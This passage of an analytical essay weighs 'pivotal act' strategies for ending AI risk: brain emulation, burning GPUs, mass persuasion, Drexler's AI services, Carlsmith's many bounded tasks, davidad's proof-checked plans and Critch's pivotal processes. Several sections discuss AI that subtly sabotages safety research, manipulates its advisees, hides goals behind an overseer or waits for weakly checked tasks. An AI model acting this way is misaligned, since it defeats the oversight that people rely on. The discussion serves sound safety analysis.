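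At *N* times normal speed, a step can therefore take at most 100/*N* microseconds. The calculation alone takes about 11. At five times normal speed, a step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculation. At 10,000 times, a step would have to finish in 10 nanoseconds. Light travels only about three metres in that time, so signals could not cross the hall that housed the chips.

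Fifty emulations running at five times normal speed would do about 4.8 researcher-years of work in a calendar week, compared with 9,600 in Arbital's example. A project could get the same work done by hiring 250 people. The emulations would also occupy about a million chips and cost about $2 million an hour. These figures are rough, and many were worked out with the help of an AI model. But even if the true speed limit were a hundred times higher, Arbital's example would still be twenty times too fast.

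Arbital avoids the problem by assuming that the genie can already build molecular nanotechnology (machines made with atomic precision). A forum commenter similarly suggested that another limited AI could design a factory for much faster computers. Either way, the project has to complete a second enormous engineering task before the emulations are worth having, and that task needs its own safety case.

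An AGI could shorten the route to a first brain emulation but would still have to wait for biological experiments. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons respond and change, because each batch of laboratory neurons takes one to three months to mature. It adds two to four months for tests on mice and another two to four months for scanning a human brain. It estimates that the whole process would take six months if almost everything went right and could easily take more than a year. That might fit within the two years Yudkowsky sometimes allows before rivals catch up, but is unlikely to fit within six months.

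Estimates of the cost vary even more. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue, estimated that a ten-year scan would need 600,000 microscopes costing $120 billion. One participant was Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote an influential 2008 plan for brain emulation. The 2026 analysis reaches a price of about $4 billion by assuming that engineers can combine a fast microscope with a slower but more precise method of preparing tissue, which nobody has yet done at the required resolution.

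### Whether emulation would need a dangerous system

Some critics think that by the time an AI could do the neuroscience needed for brain emulation, the important danger would already be here. A system that could work out how human brains compute, design the scanners and correct its own mistakes would be general by any ordinary standard. Running a human mind is also the least such a system could do, so developers would probably have AI beyond human ability before they had emulations.

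One reply is to separate the AGI from the machinery it builds. The AGI would design a system for scanning and modelling living tissue, and the AGI's makers would first try the system on non-brain tissue or very small brains. People would then use it without the AGI on progressively more complex animals, and eventually on humans. This gives the AGI's task a clear stopping point, and the AGI never has to model a human mind in detail.

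The 2023 dialogue describes a test of this kind. Researchers can grow a brain organoid, which is a small clump of human neurons, and record its activity. They can then slice and scan it, build a model from the scan, and check whether the model reproduces the recordings. Such a test would make it harder for a designer with bad intentions to pass off a faulty method. But an organoid has no job or memories, so the test cannot show that a person's judgement would survive the process. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* also lists working out what a model has left out among the steps that would be hardest for AI to speed up, and developers would want a general system for this kind of work.

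The reply therefore helps people check the result without making the AGI any weaker. It also leaves open whether the copies would be trustworthy. Most existing brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed. An emulation built the same way could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it would be no use for a century of research. If the rules for changing the connections were slightly wrong, the copy might think like someone under the long-term influence of a drug. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says the copy could quite possibly be "effectively drunk or insane", and doubts that even a perfect copy would remain trustworthy in such strange circumstances. The scan also destroys the brain, so a failed attempt kills a researcher.

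Research towards emulation might itself add to the danger. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers cannot reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. A project that kept its methods secret could reduce this risk, but fewer outsiders could find its mistakes.

### Making living people more intelligent

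People could instead try to produce better alignment researchers biologically. These researchers would have human bodies and upbringings, so this approach would avoid the risk of a computer copying their minds incorrectly.

The slow way to make people more intelligent is to select embryos for genes associated with intelligence. One commenter who favours a pause guessed that a few generations of selection could produce much more intelligent people within a century or two. Even a single generation would need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers. If rivals catch up within two years, the benefits would come more than two decades too late. Embryo selection also doesn't need an AGI, so it is better suited to a very long pause than to being a task for an early AGI.

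Treatments for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In the title of a December 2023 forum post, GeneSmith claimed that gene editing might significantly enhance adult intelligence. An AGI could plausibly help choose the edits, but doctors would still have to try them on people and wait to see whether the patients became better at research or came to any harm. Some harmful effects might not appear for years. Even small biochemical changes can alter a person. Common antidepressants affect emotional processing, for example, and sleep loss impairs memory. A change large enough to make someone much better at alignment research might well alter their values or judgement too.

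The AGI's part could be bounded and fairly easy to supervise if it only proposed edits for human biologists to test. But it would need deep knowledge of human biology, which could also be used to do harm. Like the emulations, the enhanced researchers wouldn't stop anyone from building dangerous AI until they had found a solution and got others to adopt it.

### Disabling rivals' hardware

Burning all GPUs is the only candidate that acts directly on the other developers. Yudkowsky uses it as a measure of power, but as an actual plan it is weak because people can build more GPUs. They would still have the designs, the engineers and the money, as well as spare machines in storage. If even a small proportion of the hardware survived, someone could continue developing AI. One engineer compared the task with Stuxnet, a computer worm apparently made by governments specifically to damage the centrifuges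 that Iran used to enrich uranium. He estimated that it destroyed perhaps a tenth of them.

Governments would also see the project as an enemy, and the ones that rebuilt would be more suspicious of each other and more hurried than before. To keep its victory, the project would have to defend itself against every major military and stop new chip factories from opening. It would probably end up governing or telling existing governments what to do. One critic doubted that an AGI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than one that fully shared human values.

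This objection undermines the claim that the task is bounded. Destroying a given set of chips has a stopping point, but to ensure that nobody ever builds more, the system would have to remain active, look for evasion and adapt to its opponents. A task-limited AGI was meant to avoid that sort of open-ended pursuit.

Some defenders suggested leaving behind machines that would keep destroying GPUs but do little else. Their critics expected people to design chips that such machines did not recognise. Machines that could learn to recognise the new designs would have to be more capable, which would make them harder to control.

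The project could accept a short delay and use it for something else. The time it had would depend on how quickly frightened governments could rebuild and on whether the project survived their response. The attack would not be strategically sufficient on its own, because the project would also need a plan it could finish in that time.

### Factories, supply chains and waiting

The engineer who made the comparison with Stuxnet also objected more generally to feats that depend on new machines. In his experience, thinking of a solution takes less than 1% of the effort of making a hardware or software system work, and the rest goes into building, testing, finding out what went wrong and building again. If thinking takes the same share of the time, even an infinitely fast thinker would finish only about 1% sooner.

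He gave lead times of 12 to 15 weeks for ordinary electronic components in normal conditions, and a year or more for some during a shortage. A finished chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks from raw material to the end of the production line. A project that needed two successive batches of components at 15 weeks each would wait more than six months for deliveries alone. It would also have to hire contractors, whose colleagues and competitors would notice such a large and unusual factory.

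His figure of 1% overstates the point. Finding faults and deciding what to change also take thought, so an AGI would speed up much of the remaining 99%. It might also foresee more faults and so need fewer attempts. But it would still have to wait for deliveries and chemical reactions, and to run experiments wherever existing theory was not enough to determine which design would work.

Another commenter answered that nanotechnology need not resemble human industry. Living cells copy themselves from simple, abundant materials without a factory, and an AGI might design machines that grow the same way. The engineer replied that somebody would still have to build the first one, and that the laboratory methods for this are slow and prone to failure. The possible delay ranges widely because nobody knows how many attempts such a machine would need.

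The engineer accepted that, despite these limits, a superintelligence could eventually take over the world. He thought that an AI acting against human wishes would have to go through the same period of construction as one carrying out a pivotal act. Slow construction would therefore delay some catastrophes as well as the attempts to prevent them. But causing a catastrophe may require less new equipment, because a single successful attack might be enough, whereas a project that ends the acute risk period by force has to reach every rival and keep doing so.

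### Persuasion, and rules instead of chips

Another candidate task is mass persuasion, which would not require the AI to build anything. One commenter mentioned AI-driven propaganda as a decisive act that might not provoke governments into attacking the project. Another thought this was only a different way for an AI company to become the world government. A campaign would also have to work wherever a capable developer existed, and one aimed at voters in the United States seems unlikely to end state research in China.

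Persuasion is also an awkward skill to give an AI that people need to control. An AI that could change the minds of whole populations could probably do the same to the operators who check its work. The change in opinion might not last either, since a rival with a similar AI could try to reverse it.

An AI that improved public reasoning would be easier to supervise than one working towards a conclusion chosen for it. It might trace the evidence for a claim, find the strongest objection to an argument, or show two governments where their forecasts differ. Users could check many of these answers piece by piece. Such help might even be all that governments still need if they already have the means to monitor AI but cannot agree to use them.

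Sceptics point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens, sometimes making them more dangerous. They say the world failed to ban it despite frightening demonstrations and many ideas for regulating it. They add that AI would be harder to restrict, because its dangers are less familiar than a plague and people could make far more money from it. Better reasoning won't necessarily stop leaders who understand a danger but expect to profit from taking the risk.

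The comparison has limits, because a government convinced that a certain system would kill its own citizens would have a selfish reason not to build it, whatever other countries did. Better reasoning would help most if the evidence clearly supported that conclusion. If it didn't, even careful readers could keep disagreeing about the danger, and the most optimistic developer would carry on.

A project could also try to change rules and institutions instead of destroying chips. If the people able to rebuild accepted a law against doing so, and inspectors could catch the few who broke it, destroying the hardware would be unnecessary. The AI could do bounded tasks, such as drafting a treaty or finding a way to share its costs. The draft alone would not end the risk, because people would still have to adopt the treaty and enforce it. If the AI imposed the rules on governments that rejected them,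 those governments would have the same reasons to resist as if it had destroyed their chips.

In the results below, a task passes a test only if the task itself has the required effect. Possible later discoveries or agreements do not count as part of the task.

| Task | Stops other actors | Beyond people without the AI | Can be kept safe | Lasts long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-only oracle | No: nobody has named a theorem that would | Yes, for hard enough theorems | Largely, though it may steer people by refusing to answer | No effect on rivals to preserve |
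| Fifty emulated researchers at 10,000 times normal speed | No, unless their work leads to something that does | Yes | Doubtful: needs a general system and advanced engineering | Depends on what they achieve |
| Fifty emulated researchers at five times normal speed | No, for the same reason | The emulation is, but 250 living researchers could do as much work | Doubtful: still needs a general system | Depends on what they achieve, with far less work done |
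| Raising human intelligence | No, unless the enhanced people find a way | Embryo selection is not; adult gene editing may be | Plausibly, if people test every proposal | Lasting, but probably too late |
| Disabling rivals' hardware | Yes, if it reaches nearly all of it | Yes, on a global scale | No known way | No, without permanent enforcement |
| Mass persuasion | Possibly, if it works in every leading country | Possibly | Poorly: the same skill works on its operators | Uncertain: rivals can persuade people back |
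| Better public reasoning | No, unless people then agree to stop | Possibly | More easily, where users can check the answers | As long as any resulting agreement |
| Drafting rules and designing institutions | No, unless governments adopt and enforce them | Unclear: the obstacle may be agreement | Plausibly, if people review the drafts | As long as enforcement |

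## Whether many bounded tasks can add up to a decisive result

None of the candidate tasks passes all four tests alone, but a project could do more than one. An AI that repaired insecure software would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and neither would an AI that helped inspectors find hidden computers. If AI systems did both jobs and several thousand others, their combined effect might make the world much harder to destroy.

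### General ability from separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described how AI could do a large amount of work without any one system being in charge. In his model, which he called comprehensive AI services, each service is a system that does a certain kind of job, such as translating documents or designing circuits. He argued that the whole collection of services can have general ability as long as it includes the service of developing new ones. When people want something that no existing service can do, the development services build and test a system for it.

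One of Drexler's examples is a translation system, which takes in one text, produces another and is finished. It would translate better if it knew a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but he sees no reason why such knowledge should lead it to make plans for the world. Training it for efficiency as well as quality also discourages any computation that doesn't help it translate. His argument conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that developers cannot give a system only the harmless skills.

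Drexler treats larger jobs the same way. Soares had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answered that people don't have to give one agent all of cancer research. Different systems could model cells, run experiments and compare funding proposals, while doctors, patients and regulators kept their current roles.

Drexler also applies the model to the danger from AI itself. Before anyone builds a superintelligent agent, AI services could simulate attacks and defences. The simulations would be biased towards the attackers, but the defenders would have far greater resources. People would then build the defences that won by a wide margin and keep watch for physical threats. If this worked, the services would be strategically sufficient together, though none would be alone. Drexler calls the idea an abstract sketch and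 leaves open how powerful governments would come to accept it. He also concedes that the same services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it. One critic added that anyone hoping to seize power before the defences were ready would have a strong reason to hurry.

In *Comments on CAIS*, his 2019 response to Drexler's model, Ngo thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He used writing the essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to divide that work between services. He also expected services that needed similar abilities to merge, because one system would be more efficient.

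Events have favoured Ngo on that last point. The leading developers now sell general models that translate, write software and answer legal questions. Drexler's scheme can accommodate this because it describes roles and how they relate, whatever systems fill them, as he explains in *The Open Agency Model*. The same general model could translate in one session and audit accounts in another. But Drexler also relies on diverse, independent systems to check each other's work, and copies of one model are not independent.

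### A pivotal act by a thousand cuts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended a similar hope in a 2025 essay on using AI labour for AI safety. He thinks that looking for a single decisive act can easily mislead people about what is needed. Many separate actions by many different people and systems could produce an equally large improvement, which he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". (He credits the point to Christiano and also cites Critch.)

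Carlsmith wants AI labour to make people better at developing AI safely, judging how risky a given step is, and holding back when it is too risky. For example, AI systems could look for signs of deception in other systems, run safety tests, or make forecasts. They could also find deals that rival developers would accept, or design ways to check that the developers kept to them. Other AI systems could make software and public health more resistant to attack.

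Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve these abilities radically but cannot disempower humanity. This is the old condition that *u*, the ability needed for a sufficient task, must be lower than *d*, the ability at which an unaligned AI could kill everyone. Having many tasks changes the condition, because each has its own *u*. AI might be able to help negotiators, for instance, before it can do alignment research. People can also raise *d* by making a takeover harder, and AI labour can help with that. Carlsmith does not claim to know that the sweet spot exists, or that developers would stay in it long enough to benefit.

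He considers three objections fundamental. People may be unable to tell whether an AI has done safety work well, an AI able to help may also be able to take over, and an AI that seeks power may sabotage safety work while doing other work properly. Sabotage is a particular problem for a plan made of small contributions. If an AI made every piece of safety research slightly worse, no single result would look suspicious, but together the results would achieve much less than people believed.

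### When small contributions change the outcome

The strict definition of a pivotal act excludes projects that only contribute to something good with many other causes, such as friendliness between nations, because removing one contribution would hardly change the outcome. If such contributions counted, almost any respectable project would qualify, and researchers would choose the ones they already knew how to finish.

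This is a good objection to calling any one of Carlsmith's cuts decisive, but it doesn't show that a thousand of them together wouldn't be. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% and each task removes 1% of the remaining risk, the first task lowers the risk to 49.5%, a hundred tasks lower it to about 18%, and three hundred lower it to about 2.5%.

The result depends heavily on the tasks reaching every source of risk. Suppose that 20 of the original 50 percentage points come from a developer that none of the tasks affects. Three hundred tasks would cut the other 30 points to about 1.5, but the total would still be above 21%, and more tasks of the same kind could not bring it below 20%. Even many improvements at careful laboratories may therefore do little about the risk from a careless one. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised a similar difficulty, pointing out that humanity's survival depends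 on how safely every developer behaves.

Small inputs can also be worth more together than separately. If an attacker needs only one way into a network, closing 990 of its 1,000 holes may barely hinder the attacker, but closing the last ten as well could make the network secure.

The objection is weakest when AI does most of the work on a problem. AI systems that did nearly all the world's work on software security, for example, would largely determine how secure software was. Even then, if AI made both safety research and the development of dangerous systems ten times faster, the same events would probably happen in the same order, only sooner. Carlsmith's plan therefore works only if AI labour improves safety faster than it improves capability, or helps people restrain capability while safety catches up.

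So a sum of small inputs escapes the objection if it is large compared with everything else in the pool, reaches every major source of risk, and does not help the dangerous side equally. Proponents have to show that the tasks meet these conditions as a set, which does not follow from each task being useful.

### Who chooses the tasks

Somebody has to choose the thousand tasks and decide their order. For some goals, people already know roughly what to do. For example, they know that insecure programs need repairing but lack enough skilled workers. AI could supply the labour without inventing a strategy. But nobody has published a list of tasks that is known to end the acute risk period. People may take too long to find one, or may be unable to. An AI that finds one needs much of the strategic ability that made a single decisive task dangerous.

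Drexler proposes that AI systems suggest plans and people choose between them. He accepts that competition will push people to let AI control missiles and financial trades, where speed is critical, but argues that in strategy, quality matters more than speed. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy allows for an immediate strike. Leaders in a hurry could still choose quickly from excellent options.

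An AI adviser might manipulate the people it advises. Suppose it recommends plan *a*, which its clients will adopt with probability *p*(*a*) and which will have value *V*(*a*) if they do. If developers train the adviser to produce good results, its score depends on both numbers, and it can score higher by exaggerating the plan's benefits to raise *p*(*a*). Drexler would score it only on *V*(*a*), so that it gains nothing by being persuasive.

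This removes one motive for manipulation, but developers still have to estimate *V*(*a*) for plans that nobody has carried out. If they rely on human judgement, they may reward plans that merely look good. Drexler expects competition between developers to favour advice that pleases users, even when the advice harms them. His scoring rule also doesn't protect against an adviser that has picked up its own aims, since such an adviser could choose which options to leave out.

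Ngo doubted that people would keep making the final decisions for long. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, a company would have no reason to keep the executive. It might then combine its AI systems and direct them to maximise shareholder value, an open-ended aim that Drexler agrees would be dangerous. Ngo also worried about the overseer, the system that assigns work to the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to plan far ahead to run long, complicated projects. An overseer with its own goals could pursue them through the harmless services beneath it. Each service might only order parts, test code or write a report, and could do so without any information about the purpose of the work.

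Drexler's answer is to divide up the overseer's job as well. He argues against combining planning, decisions, management and auditing in one process that nobody can inspect. In the open agency model, planners write out their plans so that others can read them and reject any that are poorly explained. One commenter wanted researchers to examine the planner's internal workings too. This seems right, because a written plan can describe every step clearly and still omit the reason for choosing it.

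### Confining the planner with proofs

Another approach is to have a powerful AI make the plan, but to accept the plan only if the AI can prove it safe. David Dalrymple (who publishes as davidad) proposed this in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He wanted a system that could end the acute risk period without deciding humanity's long-term future.

People would work with AI assistants to write a formal model of the relevant parts of the world. The model would have to be accurate enough for the task, and people would have to understand it as well as they understand existing science. They would also state formally which outcomes the plan must avoid. A powerful AI would then search for a plan, and a separate program would check that the plan avoided those outcomes. Other AI systems could speed up the checking but could not affect the result. If human representatives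 approved the plan, a top-level controller would carry it out by giving short, narrow tasks to simpler systems. The controller would have a time limit of perhaps a few decades.

No single model of the world is exactly right, so davidad would use a set of models covering a range of possibilities. One reader explained the idea with a plan to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate. The proof would have to show that, under every model in the set, the plan was very likely to work and to have no other large effect. If a hostile AI had hidden something harmful in the plan, the harm should show up under at least one model, and the proof would fail. The set must be wide enough to expose hidden harm but narrow enough for some useful plan to pass. The reader thought that choosing such a set was most of the difficulty and that, if the idea worked, a much smaller example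 should be possible. The reader reported that davidad agreed.

He considered his assumptions plausible and expected any failure to show up before anyone used the system, so a failed attempt would be a disappointment rather than a catastrophe. That is true if the AI cannot find a proof. But if the model contains a mistake that nobody has noticed, the proof could succeed and the plan could still go wrong in the real world.

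Another reader suspected that the proposal might only move the danger to a different step. Davidad replied that the model would mainly consolidate science that people already understood, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, at the stage where the AI had to prove its results. But as the first reader noted, finding such a plan may be about as hard as building and aligning an AGI. The AI that finds it will also be searching for weaknesses in the safety conditions, whether or not anyone intends this.

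By 2024, davidad considered the draft largely outdated and had moved on to a research programme called Safeguarded AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presented a wider family of methods with the same basic parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

Critics doubted that these parts could deliver a guarantee. Andrew Dickson argued that any proof would apply only to a simplified model of the world, and pointed out that the guarantee for a Mars lander had covered its software but not the landing. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to him and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agreed that a proof is about a model, but thought the model could be vague and still reliable. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Monitors could compare the model with reality and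 switch to a cautious backup system if the two diverged. The proof would then have to cover only a short period, provided the backup could always take over in time.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, answered that monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. He called the project "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He also complained that its advocates cited well-understood, closed problems to argue that it was feasible, but near-term AI in general to argue that it was important.

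Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids, supply chains and other fields with solid science, but is much less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people decide. A plan to end the acute risk period depends on such decisions, including those of a few governments and AI developers. She mainly hopes that many narrow applications will add up, perhaps including software without exploitable faults, protected infrastructure and screening for dangerous DNA. This is a more realistic aim than a single proof that a plan will make the world safe, but the pool objection applies again, because somebody still has to show that the narrow applications would be enough.

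### Long chains and rare disasters

A good plan can still fail because of its individual steps. Suppose that a project has 200 steps, all of them necessary, and that each one fails independently of the others. If a step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole project succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, which is about 13%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 82%. (Only experiments can show how reliable real AI systems are over long chains.)

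Checking can make up for much of this unreliability. If an AI is 99% reliable on each step, and a checker catches 90% of its failures, which the AI then corrects, about one step in a thousand still goes wrong. The AI then completes the project about 82% of the time. A second checker that catches 90% of the remaining failures raises this to about 98%.

A failed task does less damage when the tasks are separate than when each depends on the one before. If AI systems try to repair 10,000 programs and fail 1% of the time, people still get about 9,900 repaired programs. But dividing the work does not give the same protection against catastrophes. If each task has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 10,000 tasks is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total to 1%, the chance per task would have to be about one in a million. A check that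 stopped 99% of the dangerous actions could achieve this, but only if it came before the action, because a catastrophe that kills everyone cannot be corrected afterward.

A good safety record would not prove that the risk per task was low enough. A system with a three-in-10,000 chance of disaster per task has about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without one. If it did, people might trust it with 10,000 more, and the chance of a disaster among those would be about 95%.

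These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is probably false for copies of the same model. If the 200 steps always succeed or fail together, the project succeeds 99% of the time instead of 13%. If the failures are spread so that every attempt contains at least one, the project never succeeds. The total risk of disaster is just as uncertain. A one-in-10,000 risk on every task might mean a one-in-10,000 chance that the model has a flaw that makes all its tasks disastrous. The chance of a disaster in 10,000 tasks would then also be one in 10,000 instead of 63%.

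Correlation can therefore make the total risk smaller, but it makes checking much less useful. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, the project's chance of success stays at 82%. If the worker is a copy too, it may tend to make the mistakes that its checkers overlook. An AI looking for an opportunity to do harm would be worse still, because it could behave well on thousands of tasks and wait for one with weak checks. Drexler's remedy is to use diverse systems that compete with and criticise each other, but developers would have to show that those systems miss different errors.

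Even when every step succeeds, the result can be an accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of a whole system, because components can each meet their specifications and still fail together. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared in 1999 although its legs and software had both worked as designed. Investigators thought that the legs had probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and that the software had registered it as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

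Bounded AI tasks could combine in the same way. One system might delete a data centre's old records to save storage, while another designs an inspection scheme that relies on them. Both would complete their tasks, but the inspections would stop working. Drexler warns that linked services might develop risky behaviour that nobody intended, and says the problem needs further study. Checking one task at a time will not reveal such faults, and 10,000 tasks form almost 50 million pairs that might conflict.

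## The argument for action shared among many parties

One laboratory could run all of Carlsmith's thousand tasks, or a hundred governments and companies could run ten each. Critch's objection to pivotal acts concerns this difference, and he set it out in two essays in 2022. The April essay discusses the harm done by planning to stop rivals by force, and the June essay discusses how the same change might come from many parties.

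### The cost of intending to act alone

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch imagines an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. His definition of force covers any violation, or threatened violation, of private property or the norms of public communication. It includes hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data, or sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware. It also includes a machine-generated media campaign that gets a competitor closed down by legal means, even though nobody is hurt.

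He thinks the harm begins with hiring. The project needs people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As the staff grows and turns over, they will also start to distrust one another, and may suspect that a new colleague with ordinary outside opinions is about to defect. Executives also have reason to worry that developers who would break property laws and cross state borders for the greater good might one day leave with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. If the project obtains a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

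People who leave also tell rival laboratories about the plan. The rivals then have reason to fear for their machines and even their own safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong. Critch expects this fear to make them race harder and take more risks, partly to carry out their own version of the plan first.

A short forum post, *Claim*, models the point about racing as a toy game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to accelerate. Acceleration may cause a catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both, while the status quo is worth 0. If all goes well, the first to build a friendly AI gets more than the other. If both accelerate, each separately runs the risk of catastrophe, unless the winner can immediately take control of all other AI development, in which case the risk is run only once.

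Suppose that the risk is 40%, that winning is worth 0.6 and losing 0.2, and that a developer expects its rival to accelerate. If the winner takes control, joining the race has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.16, and holding back has 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.28, so the developer joins. If the winner cannot take control, both developers must avoid causing a catastrophe, and the probability that they do is only 0.36. Joining is then worth 0.36 × 0.4 − 0.64, or about −0.50, so the developer holds back. The prospect of a pivotal act can therefore cause a race that would not otherwise have happened. But if both developers were going to race anyway, a pivotal act by the winner lowers the total risk from 64% to 40%.

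These numbers are only illustrative, and the post's author had not checked the original results carefully. Still, the game shows what the argument about racing depends on. One critic of Critch thought that developers already had more than enough reason to race, in which case plans for a pivotal act would do little extra harm.

### Whether outsiders would help

Critch accepts that if the first safe AGI leaves other projects running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually, but he denies that the first developer must attack the others' hardware. He argues that well before AGI, a company will probably have capabilities that influential outsiders did not think possible. It can demonstrate these capabilities to the outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

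He objects to AGI developers planning to build the weapons, not to the weapons themselves. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he says that humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. He suggests a device that disables electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

Yudkowsky called this "obviously impossible in real life" and compared it to a fairytale about what people wouldn't need to do in a brighter world. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked how a demonstration would lead governments to jointly stop dangerous AI when they had not even banned gain-of-function research. Another commenter suggested that governments might react more strongly to an AI that could overthrow them, since they protect their own power. A demonstration that alarming could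 also start an arms race.

Critch answered Yudkowsky that he might take the same side of the bet if he were watching from outside the universe, but did not think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive. He linked to his essay *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*, which draws on conversations with about 100 people who had worried about AI early. Many institutions had ignored or mocked them, and Critch had known at least 30 who concluded that such institutions were not worth trusting. He thinks they mistook the institutions' reaction to particular circumstances for a permanent trait. AI is changing fast, and the danger becomes easier to explain as it does. For the same reason, he thinks the comparison with gain-of-function research only partly applies. He expects AI to have more impact than synthetic biology over about ten years, which should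 create more opportunities to change people's minds.

A commenter under that essay partly agreed that public discussion would change, but thought institutions would be much harder to change, as the climate movement had found. Another pointed out that officials can repeat a fashionable concern without reasoning any better about it. Both objections seem right, because a government that talks about a danger may still decline to stop it. But the sceptics have also become less confident. Wentworth later wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his original comment, because over the previous year the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, though he still did not expect a ban.

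### The immune system

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be passively safe could do something decisive alone. He takes this as a reason for no single party to attempt a decisive act. His alternative is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents.

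If one institution imposed this system on the world, it would be a pivotal act. It would be a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with one designing the emitters, say, and others installing them in their own territories. Critch admits that this requires solving a great many coordination problems and does not predict that people will solve them. He thinks the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, because nobody would be alarmed by a single group planning to transform the world, and no laboratory would have to fill its staff with people who "think like 'villains'". (The word is Wentworth's. He sometimes advises people to see themselves as villains, since those trying to be heroes often do stupid things.)

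Yudkowsky asked what "more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite all the software. He also asked how the world dictatorship that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether its drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote, adding that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until it was more specific.

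Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would work so that he could discuss how it might come about. That is reasonable when comparing two ways of building the same thing, but it leaves out the part Yudkowsky considers hardest. Another commenter objected, similarly, that they could see how a world where nobody else has the hardware to build AGI would be safe, and how an AGI could in principle bring it about, but knew of no equally concrete example of a process.

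The system would also need to use force. An engineer in the comments thought a non-nuclear pulse would still come from an explosive warhead. If so, shutting down a suspected rogue AI in another country would mean firing a missile into that country.

But ordinary laws also rely on force. One commenter distinguished a majority that enforces a common rule on a minority from a minority that uses overwhelming power to make the majority comply. Critch prefers the first. In an early version of his April essay, he referred to "legitimate" global regulation, and a reader objected that the word failed to distinguish whether a measure worked, was safe or had official approval. Critch agreed, and wrote instead of efforts by "a broader base of consensual actors". With consent on that scale, fewer people would have to be coerced and more could call a halt if something went wrong. It would not help much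 if the party refusing were a nuclear power with its own chip factories. The coalition would have far more resources than a laboratory acting alone, but it would face much the same opponent.

The line between act and process also depends on how the other parties come to agree. A laboratory with an AGI might lobby governments normally, or it might use the AGI to manipulate them. A commenter doubted that manipulation would be any better than a unilateral act. Although many institutions would take part, one party would be deciding for all of them.

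### A norm for whoever is able to act

The blogger Scott Alexander sought a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea, but thought that a group that happened to be able to carry one out perhaps should. Such a group could infer from its position that its rivals were probably close behind, that AI was advancing quickly, and that regulation had failed, since it had not stopped the group from getting there.

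He proposed spreading a norm that good people who happen to reach this position should take the opportunity. He didn't think this would necessarily speed up the race. Bad actors would do as they liked with or without a norm, and good ones should be equally happy for any other good group to act, so they would have no reason to race each other. He shared Critch's concern that a group might act before it was sure of its own AI, but thought the group could weigh that risk against the risk of waiting. He asked whether there was any reason to expect groups to be biased when weighing the two.

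Even if no team is biased, the first to act will tend to be the one that most overestimates the safety of its system. Suppose that five groups have unsafe systems, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe. The chance that at least one acts on a mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The pressure inside a project that Critch describes makes this worse, since people who have waited years for a chance to act are poor judges of whether to pass it up. A group could reduce the problem by letting outsiders with no stake in the project check its conclusion, but then it would no longer be acting entirely alone.

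The norm also depends on rivals believing that a group is good. If they do not, a public promise to act when able would frighten them in much the same way as an explicit plan would.

Another commenter thought that a developer's earlier attitude would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would advise the developer whether to act alone or with others. But the harms Critch describes would occur in the years before anyone had an aligned AGI. Someone else replied that a process might succeed before then, so that nobody built an autonomous AGI.

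### The missing comparison of odds

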